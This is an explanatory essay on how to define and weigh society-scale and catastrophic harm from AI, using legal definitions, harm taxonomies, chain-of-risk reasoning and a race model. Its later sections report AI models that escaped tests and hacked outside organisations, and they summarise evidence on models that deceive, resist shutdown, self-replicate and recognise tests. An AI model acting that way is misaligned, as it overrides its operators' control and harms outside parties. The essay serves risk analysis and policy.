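# The plausibility of society-scale harm from AI, and how to set expectations and vigilance

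## What counts as a society-scale harm

Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could harm whole societies, and about what to do while the answer remains uncertain. Some argue that harmful AI systems will spread unless their makers bear consequences for the damage. Some go further and consider catastrophe, including human extinction, a serious possibility. Others reply that such scenarios are speculative. These groups often misunderstand one another because they have harms of very different sizes in mind. The claim that AI will damage some society in some way is much easier to defend than the claim that it may end one, so harms first need to be distinguished by size.

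The most capable AI systems of December 2026 prove new mathematical theorems, write and test software, and work as AI agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Some of these abilities have already caused trouble. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Few companies build systems at this level. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's law on the most advanced models covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

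### From one person to everyone

The most useful definition comes from *TASRA*, a paper by the Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023). *TASRA* distinguishes harms to individuals from harms on the scale of an entire society, which it calls societal-scale harms. These include harms to shared systems, following a draft framework from the US standards agency NIST that gave the financial system and the global supply chain as examples. Harms to individuals and groups also count as societal-scale when they are "sufficiently widespread", but the paper doesn't specify how widespread they must be.

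A society can be harmed without any identifiable victim, so counting injured people can miss a society-scale harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), a review of 86 academic works, gives the example of subtly manipulative political messages that violate no individual's rights but together change the result of an election.

Harms on this scale still range from a bad week on the markets to the end of the species, so it helps to fix four terms:

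- An *individual harm* falls on one person or a few. An AI agent empties somebody's bank account.
- A *society-scale harm* falls on a society as a whole or on its shared systems, or on so many individuals that it amounts to the same thing.
- A *catastrophe* is a society-scale harm with very many deaths or comparable damage, from which recovery may still be possible.
- An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of civilisation or of human control over the future.

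A catastrophe is existential if humanity can never recover from it, regardless of how many people die. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Irreversibly handing every important decision to machines would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Evidence for a less severe harm does not automatically support a more severe one. Proof that chatbots had damaged the mental health of a generation would establish a society-scale harm, but it would be very little evidence about the risk of extinction. The reverse mistake, doubting less severe harms because extinction seems far-fetched, is at least as common.

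### Where the law draws the line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

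The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government.

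A bad coach crash can seriously injure 51 people. On the ladder above, that is nowhere near a catastrophe and may not even be society-scale. The low threshold is easier to understand given that it mostly triggers paperwork, with developers required to publish safety plans, assess risks and report incidents. It is also the result of bargaining. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as 100 people, and a later analysis gives 50. In December 2026, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower it to a single death or serious injury, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The choice of threshold matters beyond California because New York and Illinois now have their own frontier-AI laws, as described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

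The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. The term is older in finance, where it usually describes the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, as Uuk and colleagues point out. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* has three parts. First, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it.

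Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this definition, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that it applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines and market restrictions since August 2026.

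The Act uses a separate term, "serious incident", for smaller events, including a single death or serious harm to one person's health. If Bauer-Kahan's bill passes, California law will classify as "catastrophic" an event that is only "serious" under EU law. Comparing claims about "catastrophic" AI risk therefore requires checking which definition each claim uses.

"Catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk" both cover only harm from the most powerful general-purpose models, although the EU AI Act has separate rules for many other systems. Both terms are too narrow to define society-scale harm, because weaker systems can also cause it if there are enough of them, but they are a sensible way to single out a handful of companies for extra duties.

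### Six routes to harm

Critch and Russell sort harms by accountability rather than size: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they intended it. They start by assuming that AI has caused a society-scale harm, then ask up to five questions to assign it to one of six types.

1. *Is there a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology?* If not, the harm belongs to Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. In one of their invented stories, scientists release an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to screen applicants and police use it to choose suspects. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, some of them steal, the police arrest them, and the arrests feed the next round of predictions. Everyone contributes a piece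 of the loop and nobody owns it.
2. *Did the creators expect a major impact on society?* If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". A social media company generates artificial hate speech to train its filters, and the collection leaks.
3. *Did they expect a substantial risk to society?* Creators who foresaw a large effect but not a dangerous one produce Type 3, "worse than expected". An email assistant with over a billion users learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about the recipient, and over several years a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. The company had measured how much people used the tool and never how it left them feeling.
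4. *Did they intend to harm anyone?* Creators who anticipate harm as a side effect of profit or influence, and allow it, fall under Type 4, wilful indifference, which is the starting point of the argument that harmful systems spread when their makers bear no cost.
5. *Were they primarily acting for a state?* Intended harm is criminal weaponisation (Type 5) if they were not, and state weaponisation (Type 6) if they were. State weaponisation covers law enforcement as well as war.

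Critch and Russell claim that this list is exhaustive because of how it is structured. It follows fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts from the failure to be avoided and divides its possible causes with yes-or-no questions until every case has a place. Questions about intention could leave gaps in such a scheme. An earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy presumed that the creators of a system share one intention, but when harm arises between many systems built for different purposes, there may be no shared intention to ask about. The question about a unified group therefore comes first, and Type 1 covers any case the later questions cannot handle.

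Critch and Russell acknowledge that it is easy to make a taxonomy exhaustive. Sorting AI disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case but teach us nothing. A taxonomy is useful if it reveals new risks or points to remedies, and theirs does this fairly well. Diffuse harm calls for an institution that can monitor interactions among many systems, since no single company could see the pattern. Unexpected popularity calls for systems that act more cautiously as the number of copies grows. A chatbot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch has given good advice, but a million copies doing so at once would ruin the park. Preventing harm from indifference requires outside audits and enforceable standards as well as better engineering.

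The tree fits the industry of 2026 less well, because it has no branch for a known risk taken with care. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing plans for managing catastrophic risk. A company with such a plan presumably expects a substantial risk and does not intend harm, so any disaster its model causes falls under "wilful indifference", however much the company spent on prevention.

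The questions also all concern a system's creators, whereas much misuse (harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose) comes from people who did not create the system. For criminal weaponisation, Critch and Russell give the example of a delivery-drone program that somebody adapts to carry explosives. This fits if whoever adapts a system counts as its creator, but an extortionist who types requests into a commercial chatbot fits less well. The tree classifies every case, but its labels can mislead, so it is safer to use the types to decide where to look than to decide who is to blame.

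### Three hard cases

The "flash crash" of 2010 is Critch and Russell's real-world example of diffuse responsibility. By their account, trading algorithms from many different companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage. The crash meets the definition because it spread through a shared system, the market. But the trillion dollars measures how far the failure reached, and most of that value came back. Its lasting damage puts the crash near the bottom of the society-scale range.

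Neither legal definition would have covered the crash, because the trading programs were not general-purpose models, let alone frontier ones, and none of them did any of the three things on California's list. The crash shows that automated systems, each doing roughly what its owner wanted, can together produce a large failure that no owner chose, but it doesn't show whether such failures would stay reversible if more capable systems were in charge of more things.

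A bad habit that millions of people pick up from a chatbot is harder to classify. Critch and Russell also have an invented story about this, in which a chatbot helps people talk through the stresses of their lives. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost no regrets. The makers then release it for free, and more than half of all people in their twenties use it regularly. The chatbot often advises users to get some distance from the source of their stress. One person who hears this might think about quitting a job and then drop the idea, but when a whole group of friends hears it, quitting starts to look normal, and many do. Unemployment rises and education suffers. The trial could not have revealed the problem because it had not recruited groups of friends.

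This harm counts as society-scale under either half of the definition, because it leaves many individuals worse off, as well as the labour market and the schools. The phrase "sufficiently widespread" is harder to apply in a simpler case. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot that encourages some bad habit, and one in ten thousand comes to serious harm. That makes 1,000 people, about twenty times the threshold in California's SB 53, but the law would not cover them because there was no single incident. A reasonable working rule is that individual harms are widespread enough once they visibly change a statistic for the whole society, such as the unemployment rate or the number of hospital admissions. The rule is imperfect because such statistics change late and for many reasons at once.

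Whether a single severe cyberattack counts as a society-scale harm depends almost entirely on its target. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI's own models escaped a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was alarming because it was a loss of control, meaning that AI systems acted against their operators' wishes and could not readily be stopped. But a break-in at one company is not in itself a society-scale harm. The same skills used against a power grid or a payment network would cause one, because a whole population depends on those systems.

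The Californian definition counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, that clause would exclude an attack on the grid in which a gang steered a model step by step, whatever the damage. SB 53's reporting duty also doesn't clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one requires that a catastrophic risk has come about, and the last concerns models that deceive their own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. Lost Coast Outpost reported that Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the state.

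### Sudden and accumulating harm

Some harms are sudden, like the flash crash, which took minutes. Others accumulate, as the chatbot habit would over years. When a harm is sudden, people know that something has happened, can look for the cause, and can usually agree that a response is due, though it may come too late. An accumulating harm builds up from events that are each too small to notice. Critch and Russell compare it to lead in food. No single meal contains enough for the eater to detect, but over time the lead damages mental health, and if enough people eat it, the institutions that rely on them begin to fail too. Regulators had to test the food to discover this, because individual consumers could never have detected it themselves.

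Academic work on AI tends to describe harm as something that accumulates. Uuk and colleagues sorted the risks in 86 sources into 13 categories, including discrimination, the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy and loss of control. They concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative. They were reviewing what scholars write and deliberately did not judge how plausible any of the risks is, so their review cannot settle how AI harms will arrive.

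California's law is narrower than the European definition. An early version of SB 53 would have counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The enacted version keeps only the single incident, which makes the law easier to apply but excludes harms that build up gradually. The European definition has no such limit and can cover both kinds of harm.

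A slow harm can be worse than a fast one. The flash crash was very fast, and people undid it. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, neighbouring governments use AI software to negotiate their treaties. The software resolves each dispute to the officials' satisfaction, but the agreements grow so complex that the governments can no longer conduct foreign affairs without it. Trade declines, wars become more frequent, and no country can negotiate its way out. There is no incident to report at any point in the story. The story is fiction, and how large the harm would be is a separate question from whether each step could really happen.

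## Possible, plausible, probable and speculative

People who argue about whether something like the treaty story could come true rely on four words, and they often swap one for another.

- *Possible*: no law of logic or nature forbids it.
- *Plausible*: each step leading to the harm has a known mechanism, and the evidence rules out none of the steps.
- *Probable*: it is more likely than not, with a chance above 50%.
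- *Speculative*: at least one step that the claim needs rests on conjecture, and not on observation or tested theory.

As far as anyone can tell, it is possible that a chatbot will discover a sentence that kills anyone who reads it, but this is not plausible, because nobody knows how a sentence could do that. A cyberattack by AI agents that blacks out Portugal next March is plausible, because each step has a known mechanism, but it is not probable, because attackers could choose many other countries and months. It is probable, and not speculative, that criminals will use AI to break into some company next year. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, describes a case in which hackers used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies.

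*Speculative* describes the grounds for a claim rather than its likelihood, so a claim can be both speculative and probable. Many astronomers think that life probably exists elsewhere in the universe, although nobody has observed any. A harm can also be plausible while the claim that it will happen is speculative. Engineers know how a power failure disables a phone network, but whether an AI-caused failure would spread across a continent is conjecture. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt the catastrophic scenarios, put speculative risks in a separate category.

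Researchers do not agree on what *plausible* means. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the strength and direction of the evidence and states that it is not a probability. The scoring guide in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) defines it as the likelihood that a harm will occur in the United States in 2029. *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviewed the definitions in use and concluded that the word combines likelihood with a judgement about the knowledge behind it. The paper recommends addressing the two separately, which is good advice because a blended score of 2 out of 5 could mean either that a harm is unlikely or that hardly anyone has studied it.

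Phrases for probability are just as ambiguous. In March 1951 the CIA called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the office responsible, took this to mean about 65%. His colleagues gave him figures from 20% to 80%, according to a passage quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018). The survey results in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* also show no consensus on the phrase. Analysts most often answered 60% and policy officials 70%. In the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, a "realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to just under 50%, and a 5% chance is "remote". Someone who calls an AI catastrophe a "realistic possibility" and means a 5% chance would therefore badly mislead a reader who uses the UK definitions.

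### Answering a different claim

Much of the dispute about AI comes from answering one claim with evidence about another. Someone says a loss of control is plausible, and a sceptic replies that no present system could take over the world. That reply addresses how probable the event is this year, but not whether the steps leading to it have known mechanisms. Or a sceptic calls a scenario speculative, and someone replies that extinction would be terrible, which is true but adds no evidence for the scenario.

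Veiga reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. By that estimate extinction is improbable, so a critic who shows that it probably will not happen is agreeing with him.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines where optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagree. The researchers used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. Because settling one disagreement can resolve others that depend on it, they separated out the root disagreements. About 40% of these concerned what causes what, and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned current facts, roughly half the share expected from how often factual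 premises appeared in the arguments. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the study covers only the reasons people give in public. Still, it suggests that another demonstration of what today's systems can or cannot do will rarely settle the argument.

In one of their pairs, the two arguments do not answer each other. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology. Roman Yampolskiy, in another episode, argued that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance and that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system forever. LeCun's history is good evidence that societies recover when recovery is possible, but it cannot show that they would recover from an existential catastrophe. Even if Yampolskiy is right that safety cannot be guaranteed, disaster may still be improbable.

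### A chain with marked links

One way to clear up the confusion is to write the scenario as a chain and ask about each link separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out such a chain for catastrophes that begin with an AI-related hazard. Slightly condensed, its five links are a hazardous capability, a real-world effect, spread, failed intervention and failed recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each transition needs its own evidence.

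Each link then gets one of three marks: *observed*, *inferred* or *conjectured*. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a briefing that illustrates them. All three kinds of statement sound alike in a briefing. An officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the photographs show (*observed*). He adds that it is almost certainly military (*inferred*). He then says that the country could easily lengthen the runways and use the field for strategic bombers, and that it is possible that it will (*conjectured*).

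Consider a scenario in which AI agents attack electricity grids, the failures spread, nobody can stop them, and civilisation never recovers.

| Link | What has to happen | Mark | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous capability | Agents break into outside networks without authorisation | Observed | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this during tests |
| Real-world effect | They cut off the power somewhere | Inferred | The break-ins reached real organisations; reaching a grid's controls is a further step |
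| Spread | Communications, transport and food supply fail too | Inferred | These systems depend on one another, and network models show how failures cascade |
| Failed intervention | Operators cannot isolate the agents or restore service | Conjectured | Nobody has seen this at such a scale |
| Failed recovery | Civilisation never rebuilds | Conjectured | Past disasters caused enormous losses without permanently preventing recovery |

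The scenario is plausible up to a large blackout with knock-on failures, which would already be a society-scale harm. The full scenario is speculative, and its ending may not be plausible. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who claims permanent loss to explain why every realistic route to rebuilding would stay closed, and this scenario includes no such explanation. A scenario about an engineered pandemic would need different ratings.

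They largely agree on what is established and what is speculative. They consider it established that AI systems have improved on many measured tasks and that some can carry out long sequences of actions with tools. Research on accidents and linked networks has also identified ways that failures spread. They consider it uncertain how autonomous future systems will be, how much authority people will give them and whether safeguards will hold. They see the most uncertainty in whether severe disruption would lead to a permanent outcome.

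Their paper is conceptual and contains no new data. It describes a route that does not fit the five links, in which people gradually lose their influence by handing decisions to machines. Testing that route requires a different chain, whose last link is the loss of every practical way to reverse the process.

### What the numbers do

If each of the five links has a 50% chance of happening once the links before it have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.5 to the fifth power, which is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The outcome is improbable even though each link is as likely as not. Without the last link, failed recovery, the chance is 1 in 16, or about 6%, so on these numbers a catastrophe is twice as likely as a permanent one.

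These figures are only illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put numbers on the links. But the arithmetic shows why reasonable people reach such different conclusions. If each link has a probability of 70%, the whole chain has a probability of 17%. At 30% per link, it is about 0.2%. A moderate disagreement about every link therefore produces about a seventyfold difference in the result.

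The condition "once the links before it have happened" is easy to forget. People tend to estimate each link in isolation and multiply the results, which is correct only if the links are independent. Suppose a chain has five links and two futures are equally likely, a careless one in which each link has an 80% chance and a careful one in which each has a 20% chance. Each link has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives the whole chain about a 3% chance. But the chain has a 33% chance in the careless future and almost none in the careful one, so its overall chance is about 16%, five times as high. Real safeguards can share a weakness in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that protections that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications or the same model.

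Dependence between steps can also make a chain less likely. If the early damage frightens people into acting, the probabilities of failed intervention and failed recovery might each drop to 20%, which would lower the total probability to 0.5%.

Several routes may lead to the same outcome, so refuting one does not rule out the others. Besides the gradual loss of influence, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill everyone by whether anyone intended it and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. If five independent routes each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%.

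However, routes are rarely independent. Many of them need recovery to fail, so good disaster preparation would obstruct them all at once. If the five routes always succeeded or failed together, the total probability would fall back to 3%. A longer list of routes doesn't necessarily mean more risk either, because splitting one route into ten variants divides its probability among them.

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture and so makes it feel more likely, but each detail can only lower its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this effect in the early 1980s. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and asked others about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. People gave the earthquake version higher estimates, although every such flood is also a flood in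 North America. A vivid account of how AI kills everyone by a given year is therefore less likely than it feels, and the same is true of detailed reassuring stories. For example, LeCun expects personal AI assistants to protect people from manipulation by other AI systems, but this requires the assistants to be at least as capable as the attackers and to filter out attacks reliably.

### How far ahead it is worth looking

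In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that studying the later links can be worthwhile even if they are conjecture. Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change how people build it.

Some of the objections Lazar considers are moral. Forecasts of powerful AI may lend credibility to the companies' marketing and draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Fixating on the worst outcomes also gives no guidance for the more likely ones, in which AI transforms society without destroying it. Other objections concern knowledge. Forecasters have a poor record, and they often slip into technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a technology's effects from its properties without studying the society that adopts it. Lazar accepts a good deal of this.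 He cites the premature forecasts that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions on its own, and he thinks much of the theory of existential risk from AI is similarly deterministic.

He responds by giving up unconditional prediction and asking what hazards would follow *if* AI agents could do complex tasks without supervision, in an economy that a few large platforms already dominate. He thinks power would tend to concentrate further. This assesses a later step in the chain on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Such a claim does not promote the technology, since it leaves open whether agents will ever get that good. He also says it is an empirical question whether concern about future harm takes attention from present harm.

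He thinks this work is most needed when progress is fast, research can reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some influence over them. He grants that the speed of AI deployment is contentious. His main example of success is algorithmic discrimination, which he thinks did less damage than people feared because researchers warned about it early. That may be right, but the damage would also have been less than feared if the fears had been exaggerated, and he gives no evidence that distinguishes the two explanations.

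Lazar thinks foresight is useful only within what he calls the technological horizon, the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. He thinks looking beyond it is generally a bad strategy. He still places transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every sector of society, inside the horizon. He expects it to resemble today's systems in design, come from today's leading companies, and arrive in a world that still looks broadly familiar.

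The argument is strongest for the moment when such systems arrive and weaker for the years afterwards, because a technology that changes nearly every sector also changes the institutions the forecast relied on. Lazar admits that projecting that far ahead is epistemically risky. His time horizon therefore suits the early steps towards most catastrophes much better than the later ones, and a failure to recover will usually fall beyond it.

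### The evidence on loss of control

Loss of control is the scenario experts disagree about most openly. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), with advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as still "unusually ambiguous". This means that the evidence does not yet favour any one answer strongly enough to exclude the others, not that the risk is small or the odds are even.

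Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: systems that can undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they reported early signs of these capabilities, mostly in laboratories, but not at a level that would enable a loss of control. That assessment was soon out of date, as the Hugging Face attack became public in July, and days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, although observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails. Bengio and colleagues are still right that nobody can reliably predict how today's capabilities and propensities will develop as systems improve.

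Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence more formally, using 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. For each study they asked whether it measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Overall they called loss of control "weakly plausible". Deception had the broadest support, but it was unclear whether the models were deceiving on purpose or following patterns that an artificial prompt had suggested. They graded autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to make and maintain copies of itself, as "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted.

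No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. That may never change for the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test could itself cause a disaster. The grades are also dated, since they cover systems only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", whereas Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The newer observation should take precedence on that narrower point. Uuk and colleagues sensibly recommend responding to weak evidence by gathering better evidence rather than dismissing the risk.

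### Who has to prove what

While the evidence stays ambiguous, whoever does not have to prove anything wins. Two thought experiments help to assign the burden.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new painkiller after testing it on 3,000 people, none of whom died. A trial of that size can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate above about 1 in 1,000, so the drug could still kill up to about 10,000 people if ten million took it. The company should not dismiss fatal reactions as speculative just because nobody has seen one. It should bear the burden of proof, because it profits from the sale and can run a larger trial, which its customers cannot do. If the drug treated a disease that killed thousands of people every month, people would also die because of the delay. The company would still have to provide evidence, but a regulator could reasonably accept less of it.

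The other case is a bridge of a new design. No vehicle has ever crossed it, but its engineer has tested the steel and can calculate the load on every part. Suppose a critic says the bridge might fail in some way no engineer has thought of. He is right, but if that were enough to close this bridge, it would close every new one. If he says instead that a steady wind could set the deck swinging, he has named a mechanism, and the engineer has to answer him before anyone drives across.

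A critic only has to describe a plausible way for the harm to happen, not show that it is probable. Once the critic has done so, the builder must provide evidence that the risk is acceptably small. Disability Rights UK's *Risk of harm need not be ‘more likely than not’* describes a similar view reached by British judges. Officials had refused a disability benefit to people with epilepsy unless a seizure was more likely than not each time they prepared food. The judges rejected that rule and required decision makers to ask whether there is a real possibility of harm, and how great the harm might be.

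AI developers are worse placed than either the drug company or the engineer. They cannot run a trial for extinction, and they have no tested theory for predicting how a much more capable model will behave, so demanding proof that their systems could never cause a catastrophe would amount to a ban. But they can produce evidence about single links in the chain. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often intervention then succeeds. Prohibiting a system also has significant drawbacks, so people who propose it should provide evidence that it would break the chain and not just move the work to another company or country.

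## Why harmful AI systems would spread if their makers bore no cost

Banning a system achieves little if another company simply builds it instead. The same worry about competition drives the first of the three main arguments about society-scale harm. Its proponents hold that harmful AI systems will spread unless the people who build and deploy them bear consequences, such as damages, fines, lost sales or a ban. Nobody in the argument has to be malicious. It has five premises:

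1. *Part of the harm falls on outsiders.* Economists call this an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. If a company's AI agent breaks into a stranger's database while doing a job, the company keeps the fee and the stranger pays for the repairs.
2. *Care costs time or money.* Testing delays a release, and safeguards against dangerous requests also block some harmless ones from paying customers.
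3. *Rivals who skip it gain ground.* They release sooner, charge less, or both.
4. *Competitors copy what succeeds.* Careless methods then spread from one company to the rest.
5. *Goodwill alone does not hold.* A conscientious company can pay for care out of its own pocket for a while, but it loses ground each year that it does.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second and third are more open to dispute, because a carelessly made product may also be a bad one that nobody wants to buy. The conclusion concerns only the direction in which an industry moves, not how much damage results. Companies could compete recklessly for years and cause nothing worse than minor annoyances.

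### A company that profits from its users' problems

Critch and Russell illustrate wilful indifference, Type 4 in their taxonomy, with an invented company called X-corp. It uses automated A/B testing, in which software tries different versions of a product and keeps whichever attracts more users. The winning versions turn out to make users cause problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. For example, an email assistant might write messages so long that the recipients need the same assistant to summarise them.

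X-corp grows quickly and makes a lot of money. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the tests benefit users, but changing a profitable strategy never seems convenient. One of them arranges an audit by an outside non-profit. The testing system is too opaque for the auditors to analyse, no law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and opponents of the audit say that no existing technology could. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp keeps expanding and harming its users.

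X-corp chose to maximise its number of users, which caused harm that nobody at the company chose. Customers cannot easily punish X-corp by leaving, because each new user makes life harder for people without the tool. Critch and Russell conclude that a company in this position will struggle to reform unless it faces some chance of exposure or intervention from outside.

X-corp has no competitors in the story, but another of their stories shows the effect of competition. Software that can do managers' jobs spreads through every industry. Companies that insist on keeping people in charge quickly fall behind because they cannot match the prices of their automated rivals. Eventually almost every company has either automated fully or closed.

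Both stories are fiction, so they can show that the mechanism is coherent but not how often it operates. Critch and Russell cite the oil and tobacco industries, which resisted regulation for years, as real precedents. They also warn that if only a few places adopt rules, harmful algorithms may continue to operate elsewhere.

### A race between two companies

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a mathematical model of the claims about cost, speed and copying. Two companies race to dominate some field through AI, and the finish is W development steps away. The rules are as follows:

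- In each round, a company plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs an amount c and moves the company forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1.
- Each round also brings in some income, b, which the two companies share in proportion to their speeds.
- The first company to finish wins a prize, B. If they tie, they split it.
- A company that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of suffering a disaster, which wipes out its earnings. A company that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk.
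- In each round there is also a chance that an UNSAFE company is found out, and then it earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 such players. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then copy their rival's previous move. From time to time, a player compares its average earnings per round with another player's, and it is more likely to adopt the other's strategy the more the other earns. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. Strategies spread by being profitable, so the model works without assuming that players have foresight or bad intentions.

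### Why the unsafe strategy wins

The most worrying case is a short race for a huge prize, where each round's income and costs hardly matter. Suppose the prize is 10,000, the finish is 100 steps away, UNSAFE companies move 1.5 times as fast, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

Two SAFE companies tie after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Two UNSAFE companies tie after about 67 rounds and get 75 each per round, but each has only a 40% chance of keeping its winnings, so the expected value is 30 per round. If a SAFE company meets an UNSAFE one, the SAFE company gets nothing and the UNSAFE company takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 per round, or 60 after allowing for the risk of disaster.

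| Expected earnings per round | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays SAFE | 50 | 0 |
| Company plays UNSAFE | 60 | 30 |

A company earns more by playing UNSAFE, whatever its rival does. But if both play UNSAFE, they earn 30 each, when they could have earned 50 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The general result takes two steps. First, two SAFE companies do better than two UNSAFE ones when

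B/2W > (1 − p) × sB/2W.

Cancelling B/2W from both sides leaves 1 > (1 − p)s, which means that *p must exceed 1 − 1/s*.

The second step is to find out which strategy spreads. In a large population, the favoured strategy is the one that earns more against a rival who is equally likely to play SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE company gets half the prize from a SAFE rival and nothing from an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE company gets the whole prize from a SAFE rival and half from an UNSAFE one, which is three times as much, and it also finishes sooner. SAFE is therefore favoured only when

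B/2W > (1 − p) × 3sB/2W,

which means that *p must exceed 1 − 1/(3s)*.

With s = 1.5, the first threshold is a 33% probability of disaster and the second is 78%. Between these thresholds, both companies would be better off if both played safe, but unsafe play takes over. Han and colleagues give the same two figures, and their simulations match them: the UNSAFE strategy dominates at 60%, and the safe strategies dominate at 90%. Starting safe and then copying the rival does not help in a short race, because an UNSAFE rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it.

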